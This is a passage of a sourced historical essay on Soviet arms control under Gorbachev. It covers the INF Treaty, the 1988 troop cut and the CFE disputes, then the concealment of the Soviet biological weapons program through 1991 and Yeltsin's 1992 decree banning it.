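Gorbachev and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 889 intermediate-range missiles and 957 shorter-range ones, including 239 Okas. The United States destroyed 677 and 169 respectively. JPRS's *Arms Control* (1991), a US government collection of translated foreign reports, records that Soviet crews destroyed the last SS-20, the main Soviet intermediate-range missile, on 12 May 1991.

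Critics called the treaty a surrender because the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But Savranskaya and Blanton conclude that the Soviet military supported the treaty as a whole, despite the opposition over shorter-range missiles, because the Americans were scrapping the Pershing II.

Under the treaty, the defense industry could no longer make the SS-20, a missile it had pushed hard for in the 1970s. Kataev said that the defense minister and the party secretaries responsible for defense and military industry had made the SS-20 decision by themselves, without expert advice and under pressure from the design bureaus and factories. The treaty also allowed continuous monitoring at a missile factory, and the Americans chose the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant near the Ural Mountains, which had made the SS-20 (Lifflander, 2012, in The Moscow Times). Votkinsk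 had been closed to foreigners until then.

There is less evidence that industry resisted this treaty than that the military did. CIA's *The Role of the Soviet Deputy Minister of Defense for Armaments* (1986) describes one official through whom industry might have resisted. General Vitaly Shabanov, who had come to the ministry from the radio industry, coordinated all weapons purchases and also advised on arms control. The paper called the holder of his post "probably a conservative force" in negotiations, but it based this on his ties to both the military and industry and gave no example of him blocking anything. Industry also had less reason to resist at first. The agency's 1987 assessment calculated that investment in the late 1970s and early 1980s had already given the factories enough capacity to make most of the weapons the military expected through 1989, so Gorbachev could move new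 investment to civilian machinery without an immediate drop in arms production.

Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors for decades, but in March 1987 Gorbachev's negotiators offered inspections at any time and in any place, which was more than the United States would accept on its own territory. The final terms were still so extensive that the Pentagon created the On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988 to carry them out, according to an official history at the Federation of American Scientists. Inspection also helped Gorbachev enforce the cuts at home. The treaty banned the missiles completely, so even one left in a Soviet depot after the deadline would have been a violation, and an officer who wanted to keep some would have had to hide them from the Americans as well as from his own government.

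### The cut of 500,000 troops

The generals found cuts in conventional forces harder to accept, because the Soviet Union was ahead in them. By 1988 Gorbachev and his Warsaw Pact allies had announced a defensive military doctrine, but the commanders' plans had not changed much. In May of that year Georgy Shakhnazarov (1988), in *Comments from Georgy Shakhnazarov on Viktor Kulikov's Report*, reviewed a paper by Kulikov, the Warsaw Pact's commander in chief. Kulikov wanted more airstrips, more protected hangars and a large-scale mobilization of the allies' industry and science. Shakhnazarov pointed out that this amounted to an increase in military effort.

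Akhromeyev was willing to reduce conventional forces, but only through negotiations in which NATO also made cuts. When asked about unilateral cuts during a visit to the United States that summer, he replied, "Why should we do it unilaterally?"

Gorbachev decided to make the cuts unilaterally at the end of October 1988, after consulting a few foreign policy advisers. He told the full Politburo on 3 November, after its planned business. Chernyaev (1988) recorded in *Anatoly Chernyaev Diary Transcript of Politburo Conversation* that Gorbachev was "clearly nervous". Gorbachev said that no country spent as much per person on weapons, except perhaps some developing ones, and that if the figures came out, his new foreign policy would "go to hell". He asked who would carry out his economic reforms when the army had six million people and took the best scientists and equipment. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the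 head of government, said the next five-year plan would fail without cuts. Yazov was in the room, and everybody nodded. Gorbachev did not mention any numbers. According to the National Security Archive (2008), this let him make the conservatives feel included while keeping them out of the decision about the size of the cut.

Gorbachev announced the cuts at the United Nations on 7 December 1988. Over two years the Soviet Union would reduce its forces by 500,000 troops, about a tenth of the total. It would remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery systems and 800 combat aircraft from its forces in Europe, and withdraw 50,000 soldiers from the allied countries. The CIA's chief Soviet analyst, Douglas MacEachin, was testifying to a Senate committee as Gorbachev spoke. He admitted that his office had struggled to get even a forecast of a cut of 50,000 to 60,000 troops taken seriously.

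Akhromeyev resigned the same day. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said he was leaving because of poor health and "supported the proposals in the speech" (Deseret News, 1988). Few people believed this. The day before, Akhromeyev had warned in a Bulgarian military newspaper that the West was trying to talk the Soviet Union into "one-sided actions" (the Los Angeles Times' *Young General to Head Soviet Armed Forces*). He was 65 and may well have been ill, and he stayed on as one of Gorbachev's military advisers, so he was not breaking with Gorbachev completely. But his health alone is unlikely to explain why he left on the day Gorbachev did what Akhromeyev had argued against for months.

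His successor was Mikhail Moiseyev, a 49-year-old general who had served under Yazov in the Far East. Gorbachev promoted him over scores of more senior officers. The army newspaper announced the appointment in an issue that also carried letters from career officers. They remembered Khrushchev's troop cuts thirty years earlier and worried about the country's security and their own futures. Chernyaev had advised Gorbachev to prepare housing for the officers who would lose their posts, but Gorbachev never fully did so. The National Security Archive counts this failure among the causes of the resentment that led to the attempted coup of August 1991.

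### Arguments over wording

After the speech, the Ministry of Defense could no longer argue against the cut, but it could still influence how the government defined it. The Soviet Politburo's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Politburo of the Central Committee* (1988) record a dispute over this on 27 and 28 December. Gorbachev had promised that the forces left in Eastern Europe would have an unequivocally defensive structure. The ministry's draft called their posture "more defensive", and Shevardnadze objected that this wording would allow a different way of carrying out the promise. He also objected that the ministry was offering "permissible" openness about the cuts rather than the greatest possible, and only for troops leaving allied countries. Under the ministry's proposal, the Soviet legislature would hear about the main lines of military planning but not see the plans.

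Yazov defended the draft calmly. He said the ministry had already prepared plans to withdraw three divisions in each of the next two years. The ministry would also remove the tank regiments from the tank divisions staying in Germany but keep their motorized infantry regiments. He saw no need to reveal the whole structure "only because we want more glasnost".

Gorbachev only partly sided with Shevardnadze. He pointed out that Americans also kept some military matters secret. He said that the real reduction was 600,000 men, but that he had refused to announce that figure because 100,000 of them were construction troops, whom the Soviet Union did not want foreigners to count as soldiers. He also wanted to keep military spending secret for now, because otherwise people would tell him to cut it by three-quarters.

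The army did carry out the withdrawals. Halfway through the two years, about half the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe, according to the American intelligence paper *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawal*. Progress was much slower in the wider area that included the western Soviet Union.

### The move beyond the Urals

NATO and the Warsaw Pact were meanwhile negotiating a treaty on conventional forces in Europe. It set equal limits for the two alliances on tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains. Members had to destroy or convert any equipment above the limits. Weapons east of the Urals did not count, so the Soviet military could save equipment by moving it there before the treaty was signed.

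| | In the treaty area, July 1988 | In the treaty area, November 1990 | Moved beyond the Urals, 1989–1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 20,694 | 16,400 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 29,348 | 15,900 |
| Artillery pieces | 42,400 | 13,828 | 25,000 |
| Total | 141,780 | 63,870 | 57,300 |

The figures for the treaty area come from the official history at the Federation of American Scientists, and the last column comes from the Soviet government's *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). Units in the east received about half the tanks and most of the armored vehicles, while most of the artillery went into storage.

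The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) gives three reasons for the move. The Soviet Union was carrying out its own announced cuts, it had agreed to withdraw from Hungary, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Germany, and its defense establishment wanted to avoid destroying the weapons. American officials had told the committee to expect the destruction of some 100,000 Soviet items, but the treaty required about 23,000.

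Moving the equipment was legal, and the Soviet government did not hide it. Moiseyev gave details at a Pentagon press conference in early October 1990, and Shevardnadze sent Secretary of State James Baker a letter with figures on 13 October. American officials still told President Bush after the signing that Soviet data left out between 20,000 and 40,000 items, but by January 1991 US intelligence had lowered the estimate to 2,000 or 3,000. The move also achieved part of what NATO wanted, because a tank in Siberia could not take part in a surprise attack on West Germany, but the army could send the equipment back.

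It also reduced the amount of inspection. Inspectors could visit declared sites without the host's permission, but only sites that held equipment covered by the treaty counted as declared sites. In October the Soviet negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, had told other diplomats informally that his country would declare 1,600 sites. When the parties exchanged their data on 18 November, the day before the signing, the Soviet list had fewer than 1,000.

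### Army divisions in the navy

The same data also showed that the Soviet high command had transferred three motorized infantry divisions from the army to the navy and created a new naval force for coastal defense. The other governments were much less willing to accept this. The naval infantry and the coastal defense force together held 933 tanks, 1,725 armored vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Soviet diplomats said none of this equipment counted, because the treaty did not cover navies. They also excluded 1,701 armored personnel carriers in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which they said were for internal security. With smaller items, the disputed total came to more than 6,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

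The treaty counted every land-based weapon in its five categories unless a listed exception applied, and no exception covered tanks that belonged to a navy. The other 21 members, including the Soviet Union's own allies in Eastern Europe, all read it this way. In defense of the transfers, Soviet officials pointed out that the United States had insisted on keeping naval forces out of the negotiations to protect its own superiority at sea, and said they had made the transfers before the treaty was signed. Under the Soviet reading, a country could have exempted any division by changing its chain of command.

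In early December 1990 the American negotiator, James Woolsey, flew to Moscow to raise the matter with Yazov, who refused to change anything. Woolsey told him that the United States would accept the Soviet position "over my dead body". On 14 February 1991 the Soviet Union submitted revised data that still left out the disputed weapons, and Baker announced the same day that Bush would not send the treaty to the Senate. The next month the new Soviet foreign minister, Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, asked Baker to reconsider. Baker replied that only one of the 22 signatories had "changed the rules".

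Gorbachev settled the dispute by making the General Staff negotiate the concessions itself. In May he sent Moiseyev to Washington with an order "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. Yazov had told Moiseyev that he would agree to give up the divisions only over his dead body. Moiseyev's offer let the navy keep the units but counted their weapons against the Soviet limits, and the Americans accepted it.

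The *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), issued in Vienna on 14 June, legally bound the Soviet Union to make extra cuts equal to everything its naval infantry and coastal defense forces had held when the treaty was signed. It would destroy or convert half of the tanks and artillery within the treaty area and, in place of the other half, an equivalent number beyond the Urals. All land-based equipment in the area would now count "irrespective of assignment", apart from a few listed exceptions, so nobody could again exempt equipment by reassigning it.

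The military did keep some exemptions. It could modify 753 of the armored vehicles into a version that the treaty did not limit, and the rocket forces kept their personnel carriers outside the ceilings. The naval units stayed off the list of declared sites, although foreign inspectors could still demand to see them through challenge inspections. In a separate political pledge, the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons beyond the Urals, about a quarter of what it had moved there, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the rest in sets ready for new divisions. Bush sent the treaty to the Senate on 9 July.

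### How much the high command supported arms control

Some senior officers supported arms limits. Akhromeyev wrote a plan for nuclear abolition and negotiated at Reykjavik. General Vladimir Lobov, the first deputy chief of the General Staff, endorsed the 1988 troop cut in *Moscow News* within days of its announcement. The CIA found in 1987 that the officer corps was divided over Gorbachev's program. Some military theorists favored it because they expected future wars to depend on advanced conventional weapons, which the Soviet Union could not build without a modern civilian economy.

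Officers were most willing to support negotiated agreements that removed weapons aimed at them. They resisted when Gorbachev gave up something without an equivalent American concession, or left them out of the decision. Their resistance was partly professional judgment. They were responsible for defending the country, and a commander who asks what he will get for 10,000 tanks is not necessarily protecting his own career. The naval transfers are harder to excuse, because the military had been represented throughout the talks and still tried to take back part of a bargain that its own government was about to sign.

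Russian historians still disagree about who was to blame for the break between Gorbachev and the military. Sotnikov's survey of their work contrasts Ilya Zemtsov, who faulted the high command for refusing to adapt, with Igor Froyanov, who thought Gorbachev had ignored his specialists and weakened the country's defenses. Gorbachev's methods lend Froyanov's view some support. He got his missile treaty and troop cut by excluding the chief of the General Staff from the discussions and withholding the numbers from the Politburo, and he relied on commanders he had promoted to accept the results. The CIA described one of them, Yazov, as a "politically compliant client" in 1987. Yazov helped lead the coup against Gorbachev in August 1991, two months after the settlement in Vienna.

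## Gorbachev and the biological program, 1985 to 1991

Gorbachev overruled his generals on missiles, tanks and the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the biological weapons program was still running when he resigned in December 1991. Most of the documentary evidence about why it continued comes from Vitalii Kataev, the Defense Industry Department official who also served in the Little Five. *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2011), a set of lecture slides based on Hoffman's book of the same name, reports that Kataev kept more than 10,000 pages of internal papers on the arms race. The papers on biological weapons start in 1986. Kataev helped keep the program secret, and his papers are strong evidence of what officials told each other, which was often untrue, but much weaker evidence of what the institutes were doing.

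### "Special Problems," 1985 to 1989

In 1985, the party and the government issued another joint decree on the program, the last of the three that Vadim Ivanov listed in 2013. The general secretary signed such decrees, and Gorbachev took that post in March 1985, so he probably signed this one unless it was issued before then. His signature would not prove that he had read it closely, since agencies settled their arguments over weapons decrees before the decrees reached the leadership. The program was still very large. According to *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999), Ken Alibek's memoir of his years at Biopreparat, the Military-Industrial Commission's last five-year plan gave the organization nearly 300 projects.

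By November 1986 the Politburo was discussing biological weapons, which its papers called "Special Problems". It did so because negotiators in Geneva were working on a ban on chemical weapons, which Soviet leaders expected to bring foreign inspectors onto their territory. The leaders set a timetable of about 18 months for destroying the biological weapons stocks and their production lines. Leitenberg told Congress that the plan left the rest of the program in place.

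Under this plan the Soviet Union would have destroyed its stocks more than a decade after the Biological Weapons Convention's deadline and kept developing new weapons, which the Convention banned. The leaders were getting rid of what an inspector would recognize at once and keeping the laboratories and standby plants, which they could claim were defensive or civilian.

The deadline for this limited plan was May 1988, eighteen months after November 1986, but the Ministry of Defense and Biopreparat won repeated extensions into 1990. Leitenberg found that the destruction apparently did not begin until late 1989. The plants kept producing in the meantime, and officials expected production to continue until mid-1991. By 1990 the program had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems. Throughout these years the Soviet Union told the other members of the Convention that all its work was defensive.

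The people who asked for the extensions on biological weapons were also the only people who could report whether the work was finished. Under the 1987 missile treaty, by contrast, American inspectors counted the SS-20s, so a Soviet general who delayed their destruction would have caused an international incident.

On 27 July 1989, more than a year after the original deadline, the head of Biopreparat, General Yuri Kalinin, was still recommending biological weapons to a Politburo commission as the poor man's atom bomb. Kataev recorded his figures as $2,000 "per 1" for conventional weapons, $800 for nuclear, $60 for chemical and $1 for biological. The notes don't give a unit, so nobody can check these costs. The argument was odd, since the country had already paid for tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, but the state was short of money and Kalinin evidently thought a low price might save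 a program that Soviet diplomacy was making awkward.

### Pasechnik's defection

Three months later, in late October 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He was the first senior person to leave the program. *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001), an obituary in The Guardian, credits him with alerting Western intelligence to the extent of the secret research. He told the British about a network of laboratories that posed as a commercial organization, and about work on genetically engineered microbes. The British shared his account with the Americans.

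Western governments had suspected the military sites for years, but many of their experts doubted that the weapons were worth having. Christopher Davis, who later led the British group that visited Soviet institutes, told PBS that after 1969 people wrongly came to believe that the Americans had given up biological weapons because they did not work, and that the Soviet Union therefore would not bother to develop them. This belief was hard to maintain after the debriefing of Pasechnik, which took several months, because he had run one of the institutes. President Bush did not mention the subject when he met Gorbachev at Malta on 2 and 3 December 1989.

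The defection persuaded at least one powerful official in Moscow that the Soviet Union should close its biological weapons production lines. Savva Yermoshin, the KGB officer in charge of security at Biopreparat's headquarters, told Alibek that the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, had recommended this in a letter to Gorbachev. Kryuchkov argued that the program was no longer secret, and that closing the lines might even help by forcing the Americans to open their own facilities. His first deputy disagreed.

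Alibek supported the idea as a way to preserve the program, not to disarm. Pasechnik knew the research well but little about production. Alibek thought that if Biopreparat scrapped much of its production equipment before foreigners saw it, it might keep its research, and with the microbes still in storage it could be back at full capacity in three or four months. He and Yermoshin took the proposal to Valery Bykov, the head of the Ministry of Medical Industry, which then included Biopreparat. Bykov told them it would never happen and sent them away.

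Alibek heard this story from Yermoshin and does not report seeing Kryuchkov's memorandum himself. If the memorandum existed, Gorbachev had the KGB head's support for at least a partial shutdown while the Ministry of Defense was opposing every concession.

### The Foreign Ministry's draft of January 1990

Soviet officials knew Pasechnik would talk and began preparing for questions. An internal note of 19 December 1989 recorded a high-level decision to keep blaming natural causes for the Sverdlovsk outbreak, though it also contained a hint that the military compound might be involved. Hoffman translated this note and several others from Kataev's collection, and they are the main source for what followed. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) describes it as a struggle inside the Kremlin.

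On 5 January 1990 the Foreign Ministry sent 15 people a draft Central Committee resolution. It proposed exchanging some information with the Americans on biological questions and telling Western governments that the Soviet Union was investigating the Sverdlovsk accident. This was a very small step, because the diplomats were not suggesting that anyone admit to a weapons program.

The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected five days later. He denied that there had been an accident at the military compound. He also opposed any exchange with the Americans, because it would contradict the Soviet Union's repeated statements that it had never had biological weapons.

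The Foreign Ministry gave up within a day. On 11 January Viktor Karpov, the deputy foreign minister, called his own ministry's text "unfortunate ambiguous wording" and struck it out. Two members of the Central Committee staff, one of them Kataev, then complained that Karpov should never have circulated the draft, since he had "no right to disclose" information about biological weapons. In 1988 Karpov had announced the Soviet offer to dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, a subject on which diplomats were allowed to have a position. On biological weapons, the officials in charge of secrecy treated even a discussion among 15 Soviet colleagues as a leak.

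### The decree of May 1990

According to Alibek, Biopreparat still had plenty of money in 1990. The general who handled military programs at the state planning committee told him that the year's budget included 300 million rubles that Biopreparat had not found a use for. When Alibek suggested spending some of it on civilian medicine, the general was annoyed.

The Military-Industrial Commission also arranged for Alibek to meet a general from the KGB and another from military intelligence. He asked them for the locations, commanders, agents and tests of the American biological weapons program, so that the Soviet side could answer its accusers. A few weeks later the generals named Plum Island, an animal quarantine center near New York, and a production site that he knew the Americans had abandoned in the 1950s. He told them that all this was in the open literature. Alibek was shaken that the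 KGB had found no evidence of an American program, because such evidence would have been extremely useful and the agency had every reason to look hard for it.

Alibek then proposed that Biopreparat ask Gorbachev to end its offensive work by decree. Kalinin agreed, apparently because the decree would also free Biopreparat from Bykov's ministry. Alibek and a colleague drafted four paragraphs. The first ended Biopreparat's role in offensive warfare and the last separated it from the ministry. Kalinin took the draft to the Kremlin and telephoned one of Gorbachev's assistants every day to ask about it. On 5 May 1990 he showed Alibek the approved text. Somebody had added a fifth paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep all its facilities "prepared for further manufacture and development".

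Alibek protested that the new paragraph canceled the first one. Kalinin replied that "everyone gets to do what he wants to do". Alibek used the first paragraph to order a test chamber at Stepnogorsk destroyed, but he had to threaten the director with dismissal before work began. At Vector in Siberia, he oversaw the conversion of some large buildings to civilian use, but the institute also went ahead with a new building for growing dangerous viruses. Vladimir Davydov, another of Kalinin's officers, authorized railcars for mobile production plants. Headquarters never sent the decree to the institute directors.

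Alibek is not always reliable. His memoir opens with a 1988 meeting about putting biological agents on SS-18 missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had such a warhead. Alibek also portrays himself rather favorably. However, he drafted this decree and carried out part of it, and he includes unflattering details, such as his hope of saving the research. The added paragraph also fits the 1986 plan, in which the leadership gave up visible weapons and kept the capacity to make more.

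### The protest of 14 May and Zaikov's letter

On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors in Moscow, Sir Rodric Braithwaite and Jack Matlock, delivered a joint protest. One of the people they saw was Aleksandr Bessmertnykh, the first deputy foreign minister, who took detailed notes. They told him that their governments had information about a large, secret Soviet biological weapons program. Both governments wanted to settle the matter without a public argument.

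The May date for the protest fits the paperwork best, because Gorbachev asked for an explanation and got one on 15 May. Leitenberg's testimony to Congress instead puts the protest in mid-March. Alibek also describes a meeting in March at which Igor Belousov, the commission's chairman, and Valentin Yevstigneyev, the new head of the Fifteenth Directorate, discussed how to answer American and British accusations. Alibek may have misremembered the month, or the officials may have been rehearsing answers to questions they expected.

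That explanation was a three-page letter to Gorbachev and Shevardnadze from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for the defense industry. Zaikov told them that by 1985 the program had developed 12 "recipes", meaning prepared agents, and the means of using them. Anyone who read this would have known that Soviet research had not been only defensive.

The rest of the letter was less honest. Zaikov dated the work from the 1950s, although it had begun in 1928. He mentioned three military institutes, joined by 12 other organizations in 1971, but the whole program had 40 to 50 facilities. He also told Gorbachev that the United States was doing similar work, a claim Soviet intelligence could not support. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners. That is right, but Zaikov did acknowledge that the program existed, and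 misled Gorbachev only about its size, age and justification.

On the same day, Zaikov and five colleagues signed a note recommending instructions for talks with the American secretary of state, James Baker, who was about to arrive in Moscow. The CC CPSU Politburo (1990) approved them on 16 May. The instructions cover missiles, Germany, troop numbers and chemical weapons in detail, but biological weapons get only one short paragraph near the end. The Soviet negotiators were to praise the consultations already under way and offer an agreement on openness for the fall. They were also to try to remove "existing concerns", as far as possible, before the Convention's review conference in September 1991, though Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov all knew that the concerns were justified.

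### Denials in the summer of 1990

Baker raised the matter on 17 May in Shevardnadze's limousine, with only two interpreters present. They were on their way to a monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also housed one of the military's three biological weapons institutes. Baker gave Shevardnadze a short paper on what the Americans knew. He recalled Shevardnadze replying that "he didn't think it could be so, but he would check it out".

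Shevardnadze's answer was a poor one, given that his own ministry had been through the quarrel in January. He may not have known all the details, since reportedly only Gorbachev, Zaikov, Yazov and Kryuchkov were fully informed. After the protest, Biopreparat and the commission wrote a formal reply, which Alibek took to the Foreign Ministry. By Alibek's account, Karpov told him that he knew what Alibek did for a living and that nothing in the document was true.

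Bush and Gorbachev discussed biological weapons privately at Camp David on 2 June. Gorbachev answered these approaches by saying that he would find out, then that the Soviet Union had no such weapons and that he had heard the Americans did. If the Soviet records are accurate, Bush did not press him hard. Margaret Thatcher was blunter in Moscow on 8 June, telling him that her government had information about Soviet work on biological weapons and was gravely concerned. Gorbachev, who had received Zaikov's letter three weeks earlier, answered that there were apparently facilities "working in this field, but not quite in this direction".

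Biological weapons were one of 15 subjects Thatcher discussed, according to the catalogue entry for the British record in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Soviet Union* (2016). The subjects range from German unification to a royal visit, and biological weapons are listed eighth, after Lithuania.

In July Baker gave Shevardnadze a second paper, and the two men agreed to meet near Lake Baikal on 1 August. Officials met twice in Zaikov's office at the end of July to write the reply. Shevardnadze's final talking points include the statement "We have no biological weapons." He was also to say that no current Soviet activity broke the Convention, and that the leadership was considering a law to punish anyone who violated it.

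A draft of the same reply, *Comrade Shevardnadze's response to J. Baker's memo* (1990), contains the same denial as the final version. In the final version, the officials added that the leadership had taken "special decisions" and instructed the authorities to ensure "rigorous compliance". This was a little closer to the truth than the denial alone, since there had been decisions, but it was also more misleading, because the May decree had told Biopreparat to stay ready for production. The officials also added an offer of joint work on defense against biological weapons.

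Both versions offered visits to any biological facility named in Baker's paper and invited American scientists to work at those sites before the end of the year. Someone in Zaikov's office must have believed that the institutes could pass inspection, or that refusing would look worse. In his memoirs, Shevardnadze mentioned an "unpleasant story" that might have made Baker doubt his honesty. He wrote that he did not intend to tell it, but added that lying was always unproductive.

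### The visits of 1991

The three governments agreed on reciprocal visits that fall. This arrangement was separate from the later Trilateral Statement of September 1992. The Foreign Ministry let the program's managers choose which sites to open. Yevstigneyev refused to let foreigners into any military site, so Kalinin volunteered Biopreparat as host and told Alibek to decide which institutes they could sacrifice.

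Biopreparat had about 40 facilities in 15 cities, and about a dozen of them did only offensive work. Alibek ruled out showing the visitors Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because their large fermenters would have revealed the program. He chose Obolensk, Vector, Lyubuchany and Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. The visitors were bound to ask to see the Leningrad institute, and Alibek writes that his colleagues had already removed all the evidence there.

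Fifteen British and American visitors boarded a bus outside the Foreign Ministry on a Monday morning in mid-January 1991, and the KGB followed in a minivan. Alibek had been instructed to waste time. The driver went so slowly that Alibek thought they were lost, and the institute directors had stocked up on vodka and cognac. The first stop, Lyubuchany, was an easy one because it had no dangerous microbes. The director there talked for most of the morning and then served a large lunch, leaving only a few hours for the inspection. On the second day Alibek stopped Davis from using a tape recorder and gave way only after a long argument. One of the visitors asked why Kalinin, whose name was supposed to be secret, had not come to meet them.

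The Soviet hosts had more trouble explaining the other three institutes. At Obolensk, officials kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, saying that anyone who entered would have to be quarantined. At Vector, a member of the technical staff said that the institute was working with smallpox, and senior officials contradicted him. In Leningrad, the hosts said that test chambers were for agricultural projects and that a milling machine was used to grind salt. Some evidence therefore remained in Leningrad, although Alibek believed it was all gone. Hoffman records that the visitors went home more suspicious than they had arrived.

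They had still not seen a weapon filled with an agent or a production line in operation. Like the satellite analysts who looked at Sverdlovsk, they had evidence of purpose that convinced experts but that a government could deny. On 15 March 1991 Baker told Gorbachev that the Soviet Union had a "colossal" biological warfare program. Gorbachev asked whether it might all be fantasy, and Baker said the Americans did not think so.

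A Soviet delegation made the return visit in December 1991, in the last weeks of the Soviet Union. Alibek went with it to Fort Detrick in Maryland, the former center of the American program, and to the program's old production plant and test range. He had suspected since 1990 that the American program was smaller than his superiors claimed, and the visit convinced him that there was none. He resigned from Biopreparat in 1992 and defected to the United States that fall. Pasechnik had been able to describe research at one institute and the outline of the network, but Alibek had supervised the institutes and plants, and he says that American officials got their first comprehensive picture of the Soviet program from him.

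### What Gorbachev knew

There is no serious doubt that Gorbachev knew about the program after 15 May 1990, when Zaikov told him in writing that the Soviet Union had developed biological weapons. Gorbachev nevertheless went on denying it to Bush, Thatcher and Baker. Leitenberg says the documents prove this "with absolute certainty".

The evidence is less direct for the years before the letter, and Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role in that period unclear. But Gorbachev led the Politburo, which was discussing the destruction of the stocks in November 1986, and those discussing it must have known that the weapons existed. Most of the discussion may have taken place in commissions and staff meetings that he did not attend, as Kalinin's presentation in 1989 may have. He may also have signed the 1985 decree and the one of 5 May 1990 among many other papers. Kalinin's contact complained that dozens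 of documents were arriving in Gorbachev's office every day.

Gorbachev most likely knew by the end of 1986 that the Soviet Union had a stock of illegal weapons and thought he had ordered its removal. He probably did not know how large the research program was, or that production was continuing. His request to Zaikov in May 1990 suggests that he did not know everything, but he accepted a three-page letter in reply and asked for no more, which suggests that he already knew something.

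### Why he did not stop it

Gorbachev's officials deceived him. They promised to destroy the stocks, then delayed, and told him that the Americans had a program too. This partly explains why so little happened between 1986 and 1989, but not why he never sent someone he trusted to investigate. In the same years he brought in civilian advisers to check what the Ministry of Defense told him about missiles and troop numbers. He seems to have made no similar effort with biological weapons, where hardly anyone outside the program had clearance to advise him.

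Gorbachev became politically weak only late in his rule. In May 1990 Lithuania was defying Moscow, the Warsaw Pact was collapsing and the economy was failing. Matlock thought he looked "less a man in control than an embattled leader", in a cable published in the National Security Archive's *Washington/Camp David Summit 30 Years Ago* (2020). By the end of the year he was relying on Yazov and Kryuchkov to hold the country together, and a fight with the defense minister over germ weapons might have done him more political damage than he could withstand. But in 1987 and 1988 he was strong enough to dismiss a defense minister, give up the Oka and cut half a million troops, and the deadline for destroying the biological stocks still passed.

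The British and American governments made it easier for Gorbachev to do nothing. Between May 1990 and July 1991 their leaders, ministers and ambassadors pressed him or Shevardnadze as many as fifteen times, by Leitenberg's count, and always in private. They did not want to weaken a leader whose help they needed on Germany and on arms treaties. The British were tougher than the Americans, but neither government issued a public ultimatum like the American one over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which ruled out new nuclear agreements until the radar was gone. Bush signed the strategic arms treaty in Moscow in July 1991 with the biological question unresolved. Private pressure did produce the first visits to Biopreparat, which a decade of public accusations over Sverdlovsk had failed to do. A public ultimatum in 1990 might also have helped Gorbachev's enemies, but without one he never had to choose between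 the program and something he wanted more.

Hoffman lists other possibilities, including that the military wanted a strategic reserve and that Gorbachev himself wanted an option in reserve against Reagan's missile defense plan. The extra paragraph in the May decree is good evidence that at least Kalinin and the generals wanted a strategic reserve. The explanation involving Gorbachev is speculation. He declined to build a Soviet version of the American system because of the expense, and by 1990 he was seeking loans from the countries these weapons threatened.

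The suggestion that he was a prisoner of his own image is more persuasive. Gorbachev's standing abroad depended on people believing that he was different from his predecessors. He could have blamed Brezhnev for starting the program, as Shevardnadze blamed earlier leaders for the radar, but the Soviet Union had made its false declarations to the other members of the Convention while Gorbachev was in office. Even so, the British and Americans had offered to keep the matter quiet. He could have told Bush the truth at Camp David, asked for time and blamed the generals, and Bush would have had good reasons to protect him. Other people's lies explain much of the delay before May 1990. After that, Gorbachev himself chose to keep denying the program, though he was under great strain and Yazov and Kryuchkov controlled most of what he heard. Both men were under arrest after the failed coup of August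 1991, but by then Gorbachev had very little power to act against the program they had protected.

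## Yeltsin's order to stop, the failed inspections and Russia's closed laboratories since

Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, inherited most of the biological weapons program when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. On 11 April 1992 he signed a decree banning biological programs that violated the Biological Weapons Convention. Over the next two years, British and American inspectors visited several civilian sites that had belonged to the program. They never got into the three military institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), and no foreign inspectors have since.

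### The decree and the men who carried it out

Yeltsin could renounce the program more easily than Gorbachev could, because he had never denied it to a foreign leader and had told President Bush in February that a military accident caused the Sverdlovsk epidemic. According to the U.S. State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992), Yeltsin's decree confirmed that Russia had taken over the Soviet Union's obligations under the Convention and made a presidential committee responsible for carrying them out. The decree was still part of Russian law in 2020, when Russia listed it as Decree No. 390 in a report to the United Nations.

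David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits to Russian, American and British sites, described them in the *Verification Yearbook 2002*, published by VERTIC, a London research group that studies how to check compliance with treaties. He believed that British and American pressure had encouraged Yeltsin to admit the violations. He thought it had also influenced Yeltsin's decision to give up a right the Soviet Union had reserved under the 1925 Geneva Protocol, to retaliate in kind against a biological attack.

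Yeltsin left disarmament largely to people who had built weapons. General Anatoly Kuntsevich, the committee's chairman, had spent his career on chemical weapons. The Ministry of Defense abolished the department that had run the biological program and created a new one for defense against radiological, chemical and biological weapons. But Valentin Yevstigneyev, who had headed the Fifteenth Directorate and kept foreigners out of the military sites in 1990, was still a senior official in this field in 1998. Many directors of Biopreparat institutes also kept their jobs. Keeping these people was practical, since few others knew what the program owned or how to dismantle it safely. However, Yeltsin was then relying on the program's managers to report that it had ended, and a full report would have incriminated them.

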